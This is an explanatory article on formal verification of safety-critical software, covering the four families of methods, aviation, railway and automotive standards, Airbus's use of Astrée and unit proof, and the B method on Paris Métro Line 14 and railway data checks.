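# Formal verification of safety-critical software in industry and at AI developers

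## What formal verification of software is and who requires it

Formal verification uses machine-checkable mathematical reasoning to show that a program, or a model of it, satisfies a stated property in every case covered. The property can be modest, such as that a program never divides by zero, or ambitious, such as that a compiler never changes the meaning of the code it translates. The idea dates from the 1960s, when Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra began to work out how to prove programs correct. Engineers now use it in aircraft, trains, cars, operating systems and cloud services, mostly on the small parts where a fault would be fatal or very expensive. The main safety standards for aircraft, railways and cars all recognise formal verification, but none requires it.

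### Why tests cannot show the absence of errors

A test checks whether a program gives the expected result on one input. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 585 years. Most programs also keep data from one step to the next, which multiplies the cases to test. Testing can therefore find faults but cannot prove that none remain, as *Formal Methods in Industry* (2024), a survey by ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, points out.

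*Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) compares two programs, one in OCaml and one in Haskell, that compute the factorial n × (n−1) × … × 1 with nearly identical text. For n = 30, the Haskell program returns the correct 33-digit number. The OCaml program returns 458793068007522304, because OCaml's ordinary integers have a fixed size and wrap round when a result no longer fits. The two programs agree up to n = 20, so a test suite that stopped there would miss the error.

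The alternative is static analysis, which examines code without running it and can in principle cover all inputs at once. In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a given property when they run and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. A static analysis tool therefore cannot do all four of the following: accept any program, always stop with an answer, never miss a violation, and never raise a false alarm (a warning about correct code).

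If memory is unlimited, no tool can tell for every program whether it will divide by zero. Suppose one could. Take any program P and build a second program that runs P inside a simulator, where P's own errors do no harm, and then divides by zero. The second program divides by zero exactly when P finishes, so the tool could tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Real computers have finite memory, so a tool could in theory list all their states, but a single kilobyte has 2^8192 possible states.

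Every practical verification tool involves a trade-off. Patrick Cousot, who founded abstract interpretation with Radhia Cousot, concludes from Rice's theorem that "full automation is hopeless" for theorem provers. In *Is Static Analysis Successful?* (2020), he writes that the real successes came from aiming lower, either by having a person guide the proof or by proving less.

An analysis is sound if, within its stated assumptions, it never misses a violation of the property it checks. In a program with 100 divisions, a sound analyser checking for division by zero might warn about 12. Engineers can then rule out that error in the other 88, though all 12 warnings may be false alarms. A bug finder, which is built to report likely faults with few false alarms, might warn about only 3, all of them real. Those warnings are useful, but the engineers learn nothing about the other 97 divisions. Cousot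 complains that vendors and researchers use the same words for both kinds of tool, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell them apart.

### Four families of method

**Abstract interpretation** is sound static analysis that computes with sets of possible values instead of single values. The simplest sets are intervals. Consider a loop that reads an array of ten elements, in positions 0 to 9:

```
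for (i = 0; i < 10; i = i + 1)
    v = a[i];
```

The analyser starts with i in [0, 0]. One pass through the loop adds 1, so i may lie in [0, 1], and another pass gives [0, 2]. To avoid repeating the loop as many times as the program does, the analyser replaces the growing upper bound with infinity. The condition i < 10 then cuts the interval inside the loop back to [0, 9], and a further pass changes nothing. All values from 0 to 9 are valid positions, so the analyser shows that the read is safe on every run without anyone having to write a test or a proof.

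Intervals fail on an equally simple program. Let y be any integer from 0 to 100:

```
x = y + 1;
z = 100 / (x - y);
```

The divisor is always 1. But the analyser records only that x lies in [1, 101] and y in [0, 100], and from these it computes that x − y lies in [−99, 101]. That interval contains 0, so the analyser raises a false alarm. An analysis that also records relations between variables keeps x − y = 1 and raises no alarm. It needs more memory and time, because a program with 1,000 variables has 499,500 pairs that it might track.

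This family requires the least work from the engineer, who supplies the code and the permitted ranges of its inputs, then reviews the alarms. It typically guarantees that the code has no run-time errors, which are operations with no defined result, such as division by zero, overflow or reading outside an array. Astrée, the analyser that Airbus uses on flight software, belongs to this family.

**Deductive verification** can establish that a function computes the right answer, but someone has to write down what the right answer is. The usual form is a contract. A precondition states what must hold when the function starts, and a postcondition states what must hold when it ends. Hoare introduced the idea in 1969. The following function divides a by b through repeated subtraction and returns a quotient q and a remainder r:

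```
// precondition:   a >= 0  and  b > 0
// postcondition:  a = b*q + r  and  0 <= r < b
q = 0;  r = a;
while (r >= b) { r = r - b;  q = q + 1; }
```

To prove it, one needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass. Here a = b·q + r together with r ≥ 0 will do. Five things then remain to be shown:

- The invariant holds at the start. With q = 0 and r = a it reads a = b·0 + a, and the precondition gives a ≥ 0.
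- Each pass preserves it. The new values give b·(q+1) + (r−b), which is again a, and r − b is not negative because the loop only runs while r ≥ b.
- When the loop ends, r < b, and this with the invariant is the postcondition.
- The loop does end, because b is at least 1, so r shrinks with every pass and cannot fall below 0.
- No run-time error occurs. In particular q never exceeds a, so it cannot overflow.

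All code that calls the function must also satisfy the precondition. If a caller passed b = 0, the loop would run forever.

Tools such as Frama-C for C and SPARK for Ada turn code and contracts into formulas of this kind and pass them to automatic solvers. The engineer usually supplies the contracts and the harder invariants, and there is a theoretical reason for this extra work. Cousot and two colleagues proved in 2018 that, when there are infinitely many possible assertions, finding correct ones is strictly harder than checking ones a person has supplied. If a solver fails to prove a formula, the engineer must also find out whether the code is wrong, the contract is too weak or the solver ran out of time. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, say these tools give fewer false alarms than general-purpose analysers that work without contracts, though Moy's employer,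 AdaCore, sells one of the contract-based tools.

**Model checking** automatically explores all the states of a program, or of a model of it, to see whether a rule can be broken. A typical rule is that two processes never write to the same record at the same moment. The engineer describes the system and the rule, and the tool either confirms that the rule holds or returns a counterexample, which is a step-by-step run that ends in a violation. Much of the method's appeal is that a developer can replay the counterexample like a failed test. Its weakness is that the number of states grows quickly. Thirty yes-or-no variables have about a billion combinations, and each further variable doubles that number, so engineers often check a simplified model, or only runs up to a certain length. The result then holds only for that model or for runs up to that length.

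**Proof assistants** such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle check each step of a written proof. They can handle infinitely many states and almost any property that mathematics can express, but they require the most work because someone has to find the proof. The best-known industrial product is CompCert, a C compiler that Airbus uses. It has a proof in Coq that the translation preserves the program's meaning. Cousot noted in 2020 that the production compilers GCC and LLVM are 10 to 50 times larger than CompCert, and judged that human-written proofs at that scale "become inhuman".

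The boundaries between families of formal methods are loose. Moy and Ledinot describe how Dassault Aviation combined abstract interpretation and deductive verification on flight control code for its Falcon jets, in units of roughly 50,000 lines. The engineers had a few hundred assertions about how the software must behave under abnormal inputs. They proved about 85 percent of them with abstract interpretation and the rest with deductive verification.

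### The specification and the trusted base

All four families compare a program with a specification, the exact statement of what the code must do or never do. A proof shows only that the code meets its specification, so wrong code can pass if the specification is too weak. If the postcondition of the division function had been just 0 ≤ r < b, a function that always returned q = 0 and r = 0 would have satisfied it, and the tool would have reported success. Tools can detect some gaps in a specification, such as an input for which no contract fixes the output, but they cannot detect that a requirement is missing if nobody thought of it.

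The specification is part of the trusted base, which is everything that a proof takes for granted. The trusted base also includes the model of the machine, the proof checker, the hardware, and assumptions about the surroundings, such as the range of values that a sensor can deliver. Moy and Ledinot stress that engineers must know and justify each of these assumptions. If the proof concerns source code, the compiler is also part of the trusted base, unless someone shows separately that the proved property survives translation. The verification tool can contain bugs too. Aviation uses a procedure called tool qualification to establish confidence in tools, but NASA's *DO-330 Case Studies* reports that formal tools had rarely gone through it when NASA commissioned trial qualifications in 2014.

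### What the safety standards require

The central document for airborne software is DO-178C, published in 2011. Aviation authorities accept compliance with it as evidence that software is fit to fly. Verification under it is expensive, and Moy and Ledinot report projects that spent up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development. DO-178C's predecessor, DO-178B of 1992, mentioned formal methods only as an "alternate method". The slides *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) explain that the applicant alone had to convince the authority.

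DO-333, a supplement released with DO-178C, now lets manufacturers use proof in place of the tests that compare code with its requirements, for both normal and abnormal inputs. The proof tools must be sound, and manufacturers must still test the software on its real hardware.

One complication concerns structural coverage, the measurement of which parts of the code the tests have exercised. Testers use it to discover missing tests, incomplete requirements and code that serves no requirement. A proof runs no code, so there is nothing to measure, and DO-333 sets four other tasks instead. The manufacturer must show that

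- the verification covers every requirement, and every assumption behind a proof has a justification;
- the requirements fix an output for every input condition, and an input condition for every output;
- no output depends on an input that the design did not intend;
- no code is present that traces to no requirement.

DO-333 prescribes human review or a non-formal analysis for the last task because, by Rice's theorem, a tool that found all such code would overwhelm its users with false alarms. Airbus has used proof instead of unit tests (tests of single functions) for parts of the software on the A380, the A350 and the military A400M.

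Railway suppliers in Europe long followed EN 50128. Its successor, EN 50716, appeared in 2023 as CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), and national standards bodies must withdraw conflicting standards by 30 October 2026. The European Union lists it as a harmonised standard under its rail interoperability directive, according to the catalogue entry in Genorma's *EN 50716:2023* (2023). It grades software from Basic Integrity through safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, with 4 for the gravest risks, and rates each technique at each level. For the analysis and testing of individual components the main ratings are these:

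| Technique | Basic | SIL 1–2 | SIL 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | no rating | recommended | highly recommended |
| Static analysis | no rating | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Running tests | highly recommended | highly recommended | mandatory |
| Measuring test coverage | no rating | highly recommended | highly recommended |

A supplier may omit a "highly recommended" technique if it records its reasons for using an alternative. At SIL 3 and 4, an independent assessor must accept as valid either formal proof or static analysis, each combined with tests and coverage. A railway supplier can therefore use proof instead of static analysis but must still test, whereas in aviation proof can replace testing. CENELEC also concedes in the standard's introduction that nobody yet knows how to demonstrate that safety-related software of reasonable complexity is free of faults,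 especially faults in its specification and design. This is plainly true of specification faults, because a proof takes the specification as given.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has four levels from A to D, with D the strictest. It recommends formal verification at C and D but does not require it, according to *Formal Methods* (Huisman, Gurov and Malkis, 2020). Testing against requirements has the top rating at all four levels, according to Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools. Proof can still replace some of this testing. In a published development process, the chip maker NVIDIA proves code against the requirements its engineers have written as contracts, and inspects and tests the code against the others. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* presents this process as compliant up to level D, which is the company's own argument and not an assessor's ruling.

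Most software is not subject to a standard of this sort. Car manufacturers commonly add coding rules such as MISRA C, but Cousot observed in 2020 that certification was optional for programs in general, and that any obligations concerned the developer's methods more than the result. Companies that run cloud services or train AI models have no equivalent of DO-178C to satisfy, so any proofs they produce about their code are voluntary.

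## How Airbus checks flight software for run-time errors

Fly-by-wire software steers an aircraft by turning the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces, and a run-time error can interrupt it. Airbus uses the analyser Astrée to show that its control programs contain no such errors. For other software, the company has replaced many unit tests with proofs that each function does what its design specifies. It adopted both methods largely because verification by hand had become too expensive.

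### The cost of testing by hand

An avionics team breaks a program's requirements down into low-level requirements, which describe every C function in detail. At Airbus, engineers traditionally wrote these in informal pseudo-code. A tester read the pseudo-code, worked out test inputs and expected outputs by hand, and ran the function on the same type of computer that the aircraft uses. Colleagues then reviewed the tests. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018), an account by Airbus engineers and contractors, reports that verification took up about 70 percent of development costs, that this share was rising, and that the programs were growing exponentially.

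Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues observed in *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software* (1999) that the engineers usually had general properties in mind, but the process turned each property into a list of test cases. Their alternative was to prove a property directly with Caveat, a deductive verification tool for C from the French research organisation CEA. Airbus began moving formal tools from research to its development teams in 2001 and has used Caveat in development since 2002.

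Airbus chose tools that could earn certification credit, meaning that the aviation authority accepts the tool's result as meeting an objective of the standard. Without credit, a proof is extra work on top of the tests and reviews. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels et al., 2009) reports that the first three tools to earn credit were Caveat, aiT and StackAnalyzer. StackAnalyzer computes an upper bound on the stack memory a task can use, and aiT computes one on the time it can take. For run-time errors, Airbus still relied on coding rules, tests and code reviews.

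Flight-control code was a good candidate for automatic analysis because it is generated from diagrams. Control engineers draw the control laws as block diagrams in SCADE (formerly in its predecessor, SAO), and a generator translates the diagrams into C. The generated programs have much the same structure, so improving an analyser for one is likely to help with the others.

### The programs behind Astrée

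Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, describe how they built such an analyser. Each program in their family sets its variables to initial values and then repeats one loop for as long as the system runs:

```
loop forever
    read inputs
    compute outputs and new state
    write outputs
    wait for next clock tick
```

The code doesn't use recursion or allocate memory while running, and it uses pointers only to pass arguments to functions. The main program had 132,000 lines and about 10,000 global and static variables. The paper does not name the manufacturer, but Souyris and colleagues confirm that Astrée's designers specialised it for control programs generated from SCADE and SAO, and that it works especially well on Airbus's programs.

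The user supplies the C code, the ranges of a few hardware inputs and the longest time the system can run without a restart. Nobody has to write contracts, because the C language and the machine the code runs on determine what counts as a run-time error.

The team started from an existing analyser based on intervals, which raised 1,200 alarms on the main program, or one for every 110 lines. They had chosen a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume the alarms were false. An engineer on a real project cannot presume this and must investigate every alarm. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that, at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, clearing the false alarms on a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years.

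They therefore improved the analyser instead of explaining the alarms away. They picked a few alarms, worked backwards through the code to find where the analysis had lost information, and corrected the cause. One correction typically removed dozens of alarms, sometimes hundreds, because the same pattern recurred throughout the generated code. They report the total effect and the kind of alarm each correction addressed, but not how many alarms each one removed.

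### How each refinement removed false alarms

**Widening with thresholds.** The simplest form of widening replaces a growing bound with infinity and relies on a loop condition to make the bound finite again. The main loop of a control program has no such condition. Suppose x starts at 0 and each cycle computes x = 0.9·x + 5. The value approaches 50 and never exceeds it, but an analyser that uses this widening warns of an overflow.

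Astrée instead raises the bound through a list of thresholds, for example 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. One pass gives x at most 5, which Astrée rounds up to 10. From 10, the next pass gives 14, which it rounds up to 100. From 100, the next pass gives 95, so the bound of 100 holds on every later pass. Any threshold of 50 or more would have held, so 100 is twice as high as necessary, but it still rules out the overflow.

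Many of the overflow alarms from a plain interval analysis concerned variables that count external events. A counter that goes up at most once per cycle cannot exceed the number of cycles, so the analyser keeps a hidden clock and tracks the difference between each variable and the clock. If a system runs for at most ten hours at 100 cycles a second, the clock cannot exceed 3.6 million, far below the limit of a 32-bit integer. The team's starting version already had this feature.

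Astrée simplifies expressions symbolically before computing their ranges, which can make the ranges narrower. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − 0.2·x between −0.2 and 1, because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. Astrée rewrites the expression as 0.8·x, which gives the exact range from 0 to 0.8. It adds a margin for floating-point rounding and uses the rewritten form only if the original cannot cause an arithmetic error.

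**Octagons.** Some alarms came from code in which one variable limits another:

```
R = X - Z;
L = X;
if (R > V)  L = Z + V;
```

This sets L to X or Z + V, whichever is smaller. If X and Z are at most 100 and V is at most 10, L is at most 100, but interval arithmetic gives 110 because it does not take the comparison into account. An octagon is a set of constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c on pairs of variables. The fact needed here, Z + V < X, involves three variables, so it does not fit that form. Astrée can still record the range of L − Z, which was enough to show that later operations on L do not overflow.

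**Ellipsoids.** Control programs use digital filters to smooth signals from sensors. A filter computes each new value from the previous two, for example:

```
X1 = 1.5*X - 0.7*Y + t;
Y = X;
X = X1;
```

If the input t lies between −1 and 1, and X and Y both lie between −M and M, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2.2·M + 1 for the new value of X. This is larger than M for every positive M, so no threshold can bound X, and the analyser treats X as able to take any value.

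The remedy was a constraint on X and Y together. For a filter with coefficients a and b, where 0 < b < 1 and a² < 4b, and an input no larger than t_max, Blanchet and colleagues show that

X² − a·X·Y + b·Y² ≤ k

remains true after each pass, provided it holds at the start and k is at least (t_max / (1 − √b))². The points that satisfy this constraint form an ellipse. In the example, k must be at least 37.5, and a filter that starts from zero then never produces a value larger than about 13.8. The formula ignores rounding, for which Astrée adds a margin. This refinement removed the alarms on filters and on the calculations that use their output.

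**Decision trees.** A human programmer would test a condition and act on it at once. The code generator often stores the result in a Boolean variable, does something else and comes back to it later:

```
B = (X == 0);
...
if (!B)  Y = 100 / X;
```

Suppose X is an integer from 0 to 100, B is true when X is 0, and the program divides by X only when B is false. Storing separate ranges for B and X leads to a false alarm about division by zero. A decision tree avoids this by storing a range of X for each value of B. When B is false, X is between 1 and 100, so the division is safe.

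Trace partitioning analyses the cases of a branch separately and merges the results only when the function returns. An analyser normally merges them right after the branch, which in some functions loses a link between two arrays. For example, if a holds 1 and 1,000 while b holds 1,000 and 1, the product a[i]·b[i] is always 1,000, but the merged ranges allow it to reach a million, which would overflow a 16-bit integer.

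Together, the refinements reduced the 1,200 alarms to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program. The remaining alarms still mattered because, after an alarm, Astrée continues its analysis with only the values that cause no error. Its results for the rest of the program therefore depend on someone showing that the alarm is false.

### Why precision costs computing time

Each refinement gives the analyser more facts to store and update. By the end, its invariant for the main loop contained about 82,000 assertions and filled 4.5 megabytes of text, far too much to write by hand. It included more than 16,000 numerical constants, at most 550 of which appeared in the program.

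Even simple interval analysis becomes slow on a large program. At each branch, a straightforward analyser compares the ranges of all variables on both sides. In this family of programs, the number of variables and the number of branches both grow in proportion to the length of the code, so a program twice as long takes four times as long to analyse. But most branches change only a few variables, so the team stored the ranges in trees that share their unchanged parts, which lets the analyser skip whatever is identical on both sides. This made the analysis of a 10,000-line example seven times faster.

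Octagons require more computation, which grows with the cube of the number of variables. One octagon for 10,000 variables would need on the order of 10^12 steps per operation. Astrée instead uses smaller octagons, grouping variables that appear together in the same block of code. This produced 2,600 octagons with an average of four variables each, which would need about 166,000 steps by the same rough count. The designers believed, but did not prove, that the computation for octagons then grew only in proportion to program size.

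The other refinements needed similar limits. A decision tree doubles in size with each Boolean variable. An early grouping rule put up to 36 variables in one tree, which could produce 69 billion branches. Limiting each tree to three variables kept it to eight branches, and the analysis was still precise enough. Trace partitioning can also double the work at each test, so the user switches it on only for a few selected functions.

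The full analysis of the main program took 1 hour 40 minutes and 550 megabytes of memory on an ordinary PC of 2003. Only 400 of the 2,600 octagons improved the result. When the team reran the analysis with those alone, it took 40 minutes and 150 megabytes. The team suggested running the full analysis overnight and using only the octagons it found helpful in the next day's runs. Those runs remain sound even if the code has changed since, because leaving out an octagon can cause false alarms but cannot make the analysis miss an error.

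The team tuned Astrée on the same program for which they reported 11 alarms, which is one reason for caution. Airbus provides better evidence. By 2009, Souyris and colleagues reported almost no false alarms on the kind of program Astrée was designed for. They also reported successful analyses of 500,000 lines that were fast enough for industrial development, though they did not say how many hours the analyses took. Outsiders cannot easily check such results. Cousot, one of Astrée's designers, has pointed out that industrial benchmarks are not public and that independent comparisons of tools are rare.

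### Proof in place of unit tests

Code without run-time errors can still compute the wrong answer. To check for wrong answers, Airbus introduced unit proof, which replaces the tests of individual C functions. During design, an engineer writes a function's low-level requirements as logical formulas. Once a programmer has written the code, a tool called Caveat tries to prove that the code satisfies the formulas, and the engineer guides the tool through any proof it cannot finish.

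Airbus first did this for a critical application on the A380. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) stresses that only the design phase and the unit checks changed in the development cycle. The verified code was about 30,000 lines long. According to the trade magazine *Military Embedded Systems*, DO-333 documents the case.

Souyris and colleagues describe what Airbus had to demonstrate to the authorities under DO-178B:

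- **The tool works.** Airbus qualified Caveat by running it on a set of representative cases and checking that it gave the expected results.
- **The properties cover the whole function.** Airbus used further proofs and reviews to argue that its set of written properties was complete.
- **The result holds for the compiled program.** Caveat examines the C source, so Airbus needed additional analysis to show that compilation had preserved the proved properties.

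Unit proof checks each function separately, using a stub, or simple stand-in, for any other function it calls. If a programmer misunderstands what the called function does, the proof can succeed even though the combined program is wrong. In 2009 Airbus was researching proofs over groups of functions to catch such mistakes. It also still needed to test the software on the real computer, partly because Airbus often develops new hardware along with a new aircraft, and the software tests expose hardware defects too.

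By 2018 Airbus considered Caveat obsolete and was replacing it with WP, the deductive verification component of Frama-C. Correnson's CEA slides, *From 80% to 99%* (2017), present an industrial collaboration to automate more of WP's proofs. The percentages in the title are the developer's own figures.

Airbus also changed how engineers write requirements. Its earlier uses of formal tools had saved less than they might have because people spent so much time preparing inputs for each tool. In the new process, engineers write the low-level requirements in a formal language called DCSL, and a compiler translates them into either contracts for Frama-C or most of the code for a unit test. The team can then choose proof or testing for each function without rewriting the design.

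Brahmi and colleagues illustrate this with a real driver function that checks whether a data transfer has finished. Its contract requires the function to read the hardware status register exactly once. The function must return "busy" if the busy bit is set, "error" if only the error bit is set, and "OK" otherwise. Frama-C proved automatically that the C code meets this contract. It also checks that the cases in a contract cover every possible starting state, which partly addresses the earlier worry about completeness.

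Airbus was using the process on two medium-sized projects and reported the following:

| Measure | Airbus's figure in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Code that unit proof can verify | about 90% |
| Proofs that run automatically once an engineer supplies loop invariants | about 90% |
| Design, code and verification data that tools generate | about 80%, from one small component |
| Target for savings on design and unit verification | 75%, not met |
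| Savings expected on the two projects | 50% |

The 50 percent figure is a forecast, and the company said it had no definite productivity measurements yet. Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors include an Airbus engineer, also say that replacing tests with proofs is cost-effective, mainly during maintenance. This makes sense because a team can rerun a proof after a change with little effort, although it may have to revise the invariants.

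The two methods also depend on each other. To keep its proofs automatic, Frama-C assumes that arithmetic does not overflow and that certain pointers are valid and refer to separate areas of memory. Astrée checks these assumptions on the whole program. Another analyser, Fluctuat, shows that rounding errors are small enough for Frama-C to treat floating-point numbers as exact. Airbus was also introducing CompCert, the compiler proved correct, so that results about C code would also hold for the machine code. People still had to review some preconditions.

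Brahmi and colleagues report that Airbus earned certification credit from StackAnalyzer, aiT and a data-flow checker, but ran Astrée "prior to certification". At the time, Astrée apparently helped Airbus find or rule out errors early without replacing a required check.

### How far the results depend on simple code

Airbus may have succeeded only because its code is so simple. The programs that Astrée first handled had no dynamic memory, no recursion and hardly any pointers, and they ran as a single repeating loop. Most desktop and server software has all the features that these programs lack. Blanchet and colleagues acknowledged this restriction. They wrote that the general-purpose analysers of the day were not precise enough, so they built a specialised one.

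The code was also hard to analyse because thousands of variables kept their values from one cycle to the next and influenced one another through feedback loops. The analyser could not ignore any part of the program without raising false alarms. Analysing the floating-point filters required new mathematics. The generated code stored test results for later use, which made it harder to analyse than code written by a person. The team could not ask for simpler code because certification makes any change to Airbus's flight software expensive.

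Later work relaxed some of the restrictions. The first industrial applications were to synchronous control programs, and Cousot, Feret and colleagues report extensions to parallel programs, in which several tasks run at once and may interrupt each other. Miné and Delmas (2015), in *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis*, applied the method to concurrent avionics software, and in its 2018 account Airbus judged it mature enough for a large set of such applications. In his doctoral thesis, *Static analysis of program portability by abstract interpretation*, Delmas (2022) analysed an avionics product of one million lines. He used a different analyser, Mopsa, to check a different property, namely that the program behaves the same on processors that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order. His result shows that sound analysis can handle avionics code of that size, but not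 how many false alarms Astrée would raise on it.

The objection therefore holds for the most impressive figure, the drop from 1,200 alarms to 11. A company with different code should not expect the same number from the same tool. It could trace alarms to their causes and add domains in the same way, but this would require specialists and be worthwhile only if many programs shared the same patterns. Unit proof depends less on generated code, as the driver example shows, because it deals with one function at a time and a person supplies the contract. Airbus still uses unit tests for assembly code and for C that departs too far from its usual style.

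## Train control proofs and track data rules on the railways

Paris Métro Line 14, also called Météor, opened in October 1998 as the city's first driverless line. Its supplier, Matra Transport International (later part of Siemens), started from a mathematical specification and derived the safety-critical code from it with the B method, whereas Airbus proved properties of functions that programmers had written by hand. Railway companies later began to use B's mathematical language also to check whether the data describing a line's track satisfies the rules that a proved program depends on.

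### How the B method works

The B method dates from the late 1980s. It is a form of deductive verification in which engineers prove the software while they build it. They begin with an abstract machine, which consists of variables, an invariant that must always hold, and operations that change the variables. Suppose a controller records which section of track each train occupies:

```
MACHINE      Sections
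VARIABLE     at        // gives the section of each train
INVARIANT    no two trains have the same section
OPERATION    move(t, s)
    PRE      no train is in section s
    THEN     at(t) := s
```

A tool called Atelier B generates proof obligations from the machine, which are formulas that must be true for the machine to be correct. One obligation is that if no two trains share a section and s is empty, then no two trains share a section after train t moves to s. This holds because only t moves, and s was empty.

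The abstract machine describes what an operation achieves. In a refinement, engineers replace its variables with ones closer to those of an ordinary program. Here they could use an array `pos` for the position of each train and an array `free` that marks the empty sections. The operation becomes:

```
free[pos[t]] := TRUE;
pos[t] := s;
free[s] := FALSE;
```

The engineers also relate the new variables to the old one by stating that `pos[t]` equals `at(t)` and that `free[s]` is true exactly when no train is in s. Atelier B then generates obligations to show that the new operation preserves this relation. If a programmer left out the operation's first statement, the section that t had just left would stay marked as occupied, and one of the obligations would be false. The proof also uses the original invariant, because the old section is empty after the move only if no other train was in it.

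A project can have several refinements. The last one, called the implementation, uses only constructs that a code generator can translate into a language such as Ada. The generator is part of the trusted base. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, by Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues, reports that Siemens uses two generators and adds redundancy checks on the data while the software runs.

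A proof has little value if the specification only repeats the code. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) describes how engineers avoid this in the software that triggers a train's emergency brake. The specification gives a condition that the new values must satisfy but does not say how to calculate them. All four authors work for ClearSy, the French company that develops Atelier B.

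### The size of the Line 14 proof and its results

Line 14's safety software consisted of over 110,000 lines of B, from which the generator produced 86,000 lines of Ada. A post to a system safety mailing list, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, gives the number of proof obligations as 27,800. The tool proved 91.9 percent of them automatically. Engineers proved the remaining 2,250 or so interactively in 7.1 person-months, or roughly 15 per person per working day. These figures are second-hand and exclude the time spent writing the specification and refinements. Mentre (2014), in *Scalability of Formal Methods*, adds that the engineers proved every obligation.

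Engineers have since used the method for larger programs. ClearSy's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* reports 186,440 lines of Ada safety code for the section controllers of the Roissy airport shuttle, more than twice the total for Line 14. The largest program that Lecomte and his co-authors report has over 300,000 lines of generated Ada.

Proof did not necessarily become more automatic on later projects. A typical model for automatic train protection had about 101,000 lines of B and 23,000 proof obligations. The tool proved 83 percent of these, leaving about 3,900 for engineers, well above the Line 14 figure. The engineers also added 3,000 mathematical rules to help the prover, and proved about 450 of those by hand. The proof did not cover the project's 110,000 lines of handwritten code for functions that were not critical to safety.

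Lecomte and colleagues write that after Line 14's software was proved, nobody found a bug in functional validation, integration validation, on-site testing or operation. ClearSy's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes a slightly weaker judgement from April 1998, when a manager at RATP, the Paris transport operator and the project's customer, said the software was "almost perfect the first time". Both claims come from people with an interest in the project's success. The proof also cannot account for the whole result, because tests on the finished system can reveal mistakes in the specification too. If those tests found nothing, the engineers must also have specified the software well.

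### Why RATP chose proof, and which tests it replaced

Valancogne (2012) traces the railways' interest in B to SACEM, a system that helps drivers run trains closer together on line A of the RER, the Paris regional network. SACEM entered service in 1988 and increased the line's capacity by almost 20 percent, but its highly critical software had made the project difficult. RATP, the national railway SNCF and the research institute INRETS then invested heavily in making B usable in industry.

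In ClearSy's experience, companies adopt formal methods because a standard requires it, a customer requires it, or it speeds up a process by an order of magnitude. Lecomte and his co-authors say the customer required it for Line 14. The line's suppliers still benefited, because Siemens and Alstom sell similar train control systems to many cities and reuse their B models from one city to the next.

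*Improving Railway Data Validation with ProB* (Falampin, Le-Dang and colleagues) reports that proof also allowed Siemens to stop unit testing the software it developed with B, which significantly reduced its testing costs. Airbus later made a similar change, using unit proof in place of unit tests. Line 14 still went through functional, integration and on-site tests. The line also used a coded processor, a technique for detecting computation errors while the system runs, to guard against hardware faults.

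The software's specification may still omit something that matters to the whole railway, such as a train's braking distance. ClearSy therefore began writing proofs about whole systems in Event-B, a later form of the B language. For New York's subway line 7 in 2012, it split the safety argument into models of one or two pages each so that non-experts in B could read them.

### Why track data needs its own check

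A proof about a train controller often depends on facts about the track. Siemens's calculation of stopping distance, for example, assumes a slope between −5 and +5 percent. Engineers can use this assumption in the proof, but someone must then check that it holds on every line. Siemens divides each line into sectors and installs the same software in each, with different data about tracks, switches, signals and routes.

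Line 14's developers kept software and data in a single B project. *Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways* (Lecomte, Burdy and Leuschel, 2012) explains that this made the data hard to check, because Atelier B's prover was not designed for large tables. Later projects separated the two, so that a change to the data did not require a new version of the software. People then checked the data by hand, which the 2012 paper says usually took more than six months for 100,000 items and 200 rules. ClearSy's 2020 account gives the same time and number of items but 1,000 rules, so the six months is only a rough estimate.

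Formal data validation automates this work. Engineers write each requirement as a logical formula, and a tool evaluates it on the actual data. Cloud companies check access policies against rules in a similar way. Badeau and Doche-Petit (2012), in *Formal Data Validation with Event-B*, give an example from a metro system that their company, Systerel, worked on. In words, the rule is that the position a signal protects must come after the signal, in the direction that the signal faces. In logic, with simplified names, it reads:

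```
∀ m · ( m ∈ manoeuvre_signals  ⇒
        after( direction(m), block(m), position(m),
               protected_block(m), protected_position(m) ) )
```

A block is a stretch of track with its own distance scale. If a signal stands 120 metres along a block and faces the direction of increasing distance, a protected position at 300 metres on the same block satisfies the rule, and one at 90 metres violates it. If the protected position is on another block, a chain of connected blocks must lead from the signal to it. The definition of `after` must keep track of direction along the chain, because the scales of two neighbouring blocks can run in opposite directions.

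Checking the data against such rules can reveal contradictions, but it cannot show that a signal is actually at its recorded position, so someone still has to compare the data with the track.

### From a month of checking to a few minutes

Siemens first tried to prove its data rules with Atelier B. For the metro in San Juan, Puerto Rico, about 300 properties of the data had to hold, and the prover could not handle 80 of them. Its proof steps often copy parts of a formula, so it ran out of memory when a formula contained a table with thousands of entries. Checking these properties by hand, partly with huge spreadsheets on paper, took engineers about one person-month.

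In 2008 Siemens gave the problem to the developers of ProB, a model checker from the University of Düsseldorf. For data validation, ProB checks whether each formula is true for the values in the data, and does not need to explore the states of a program. The main difficulty is to avoid trying too many values. One formula for Paris Line 1 covered 123 items and, for each item, every 32-bit integer, about 528 billion combinations in total. But the formula only mattered for integers between a start and an end value given in the data. ProB now uses such limits to narrow the range before trying any values.

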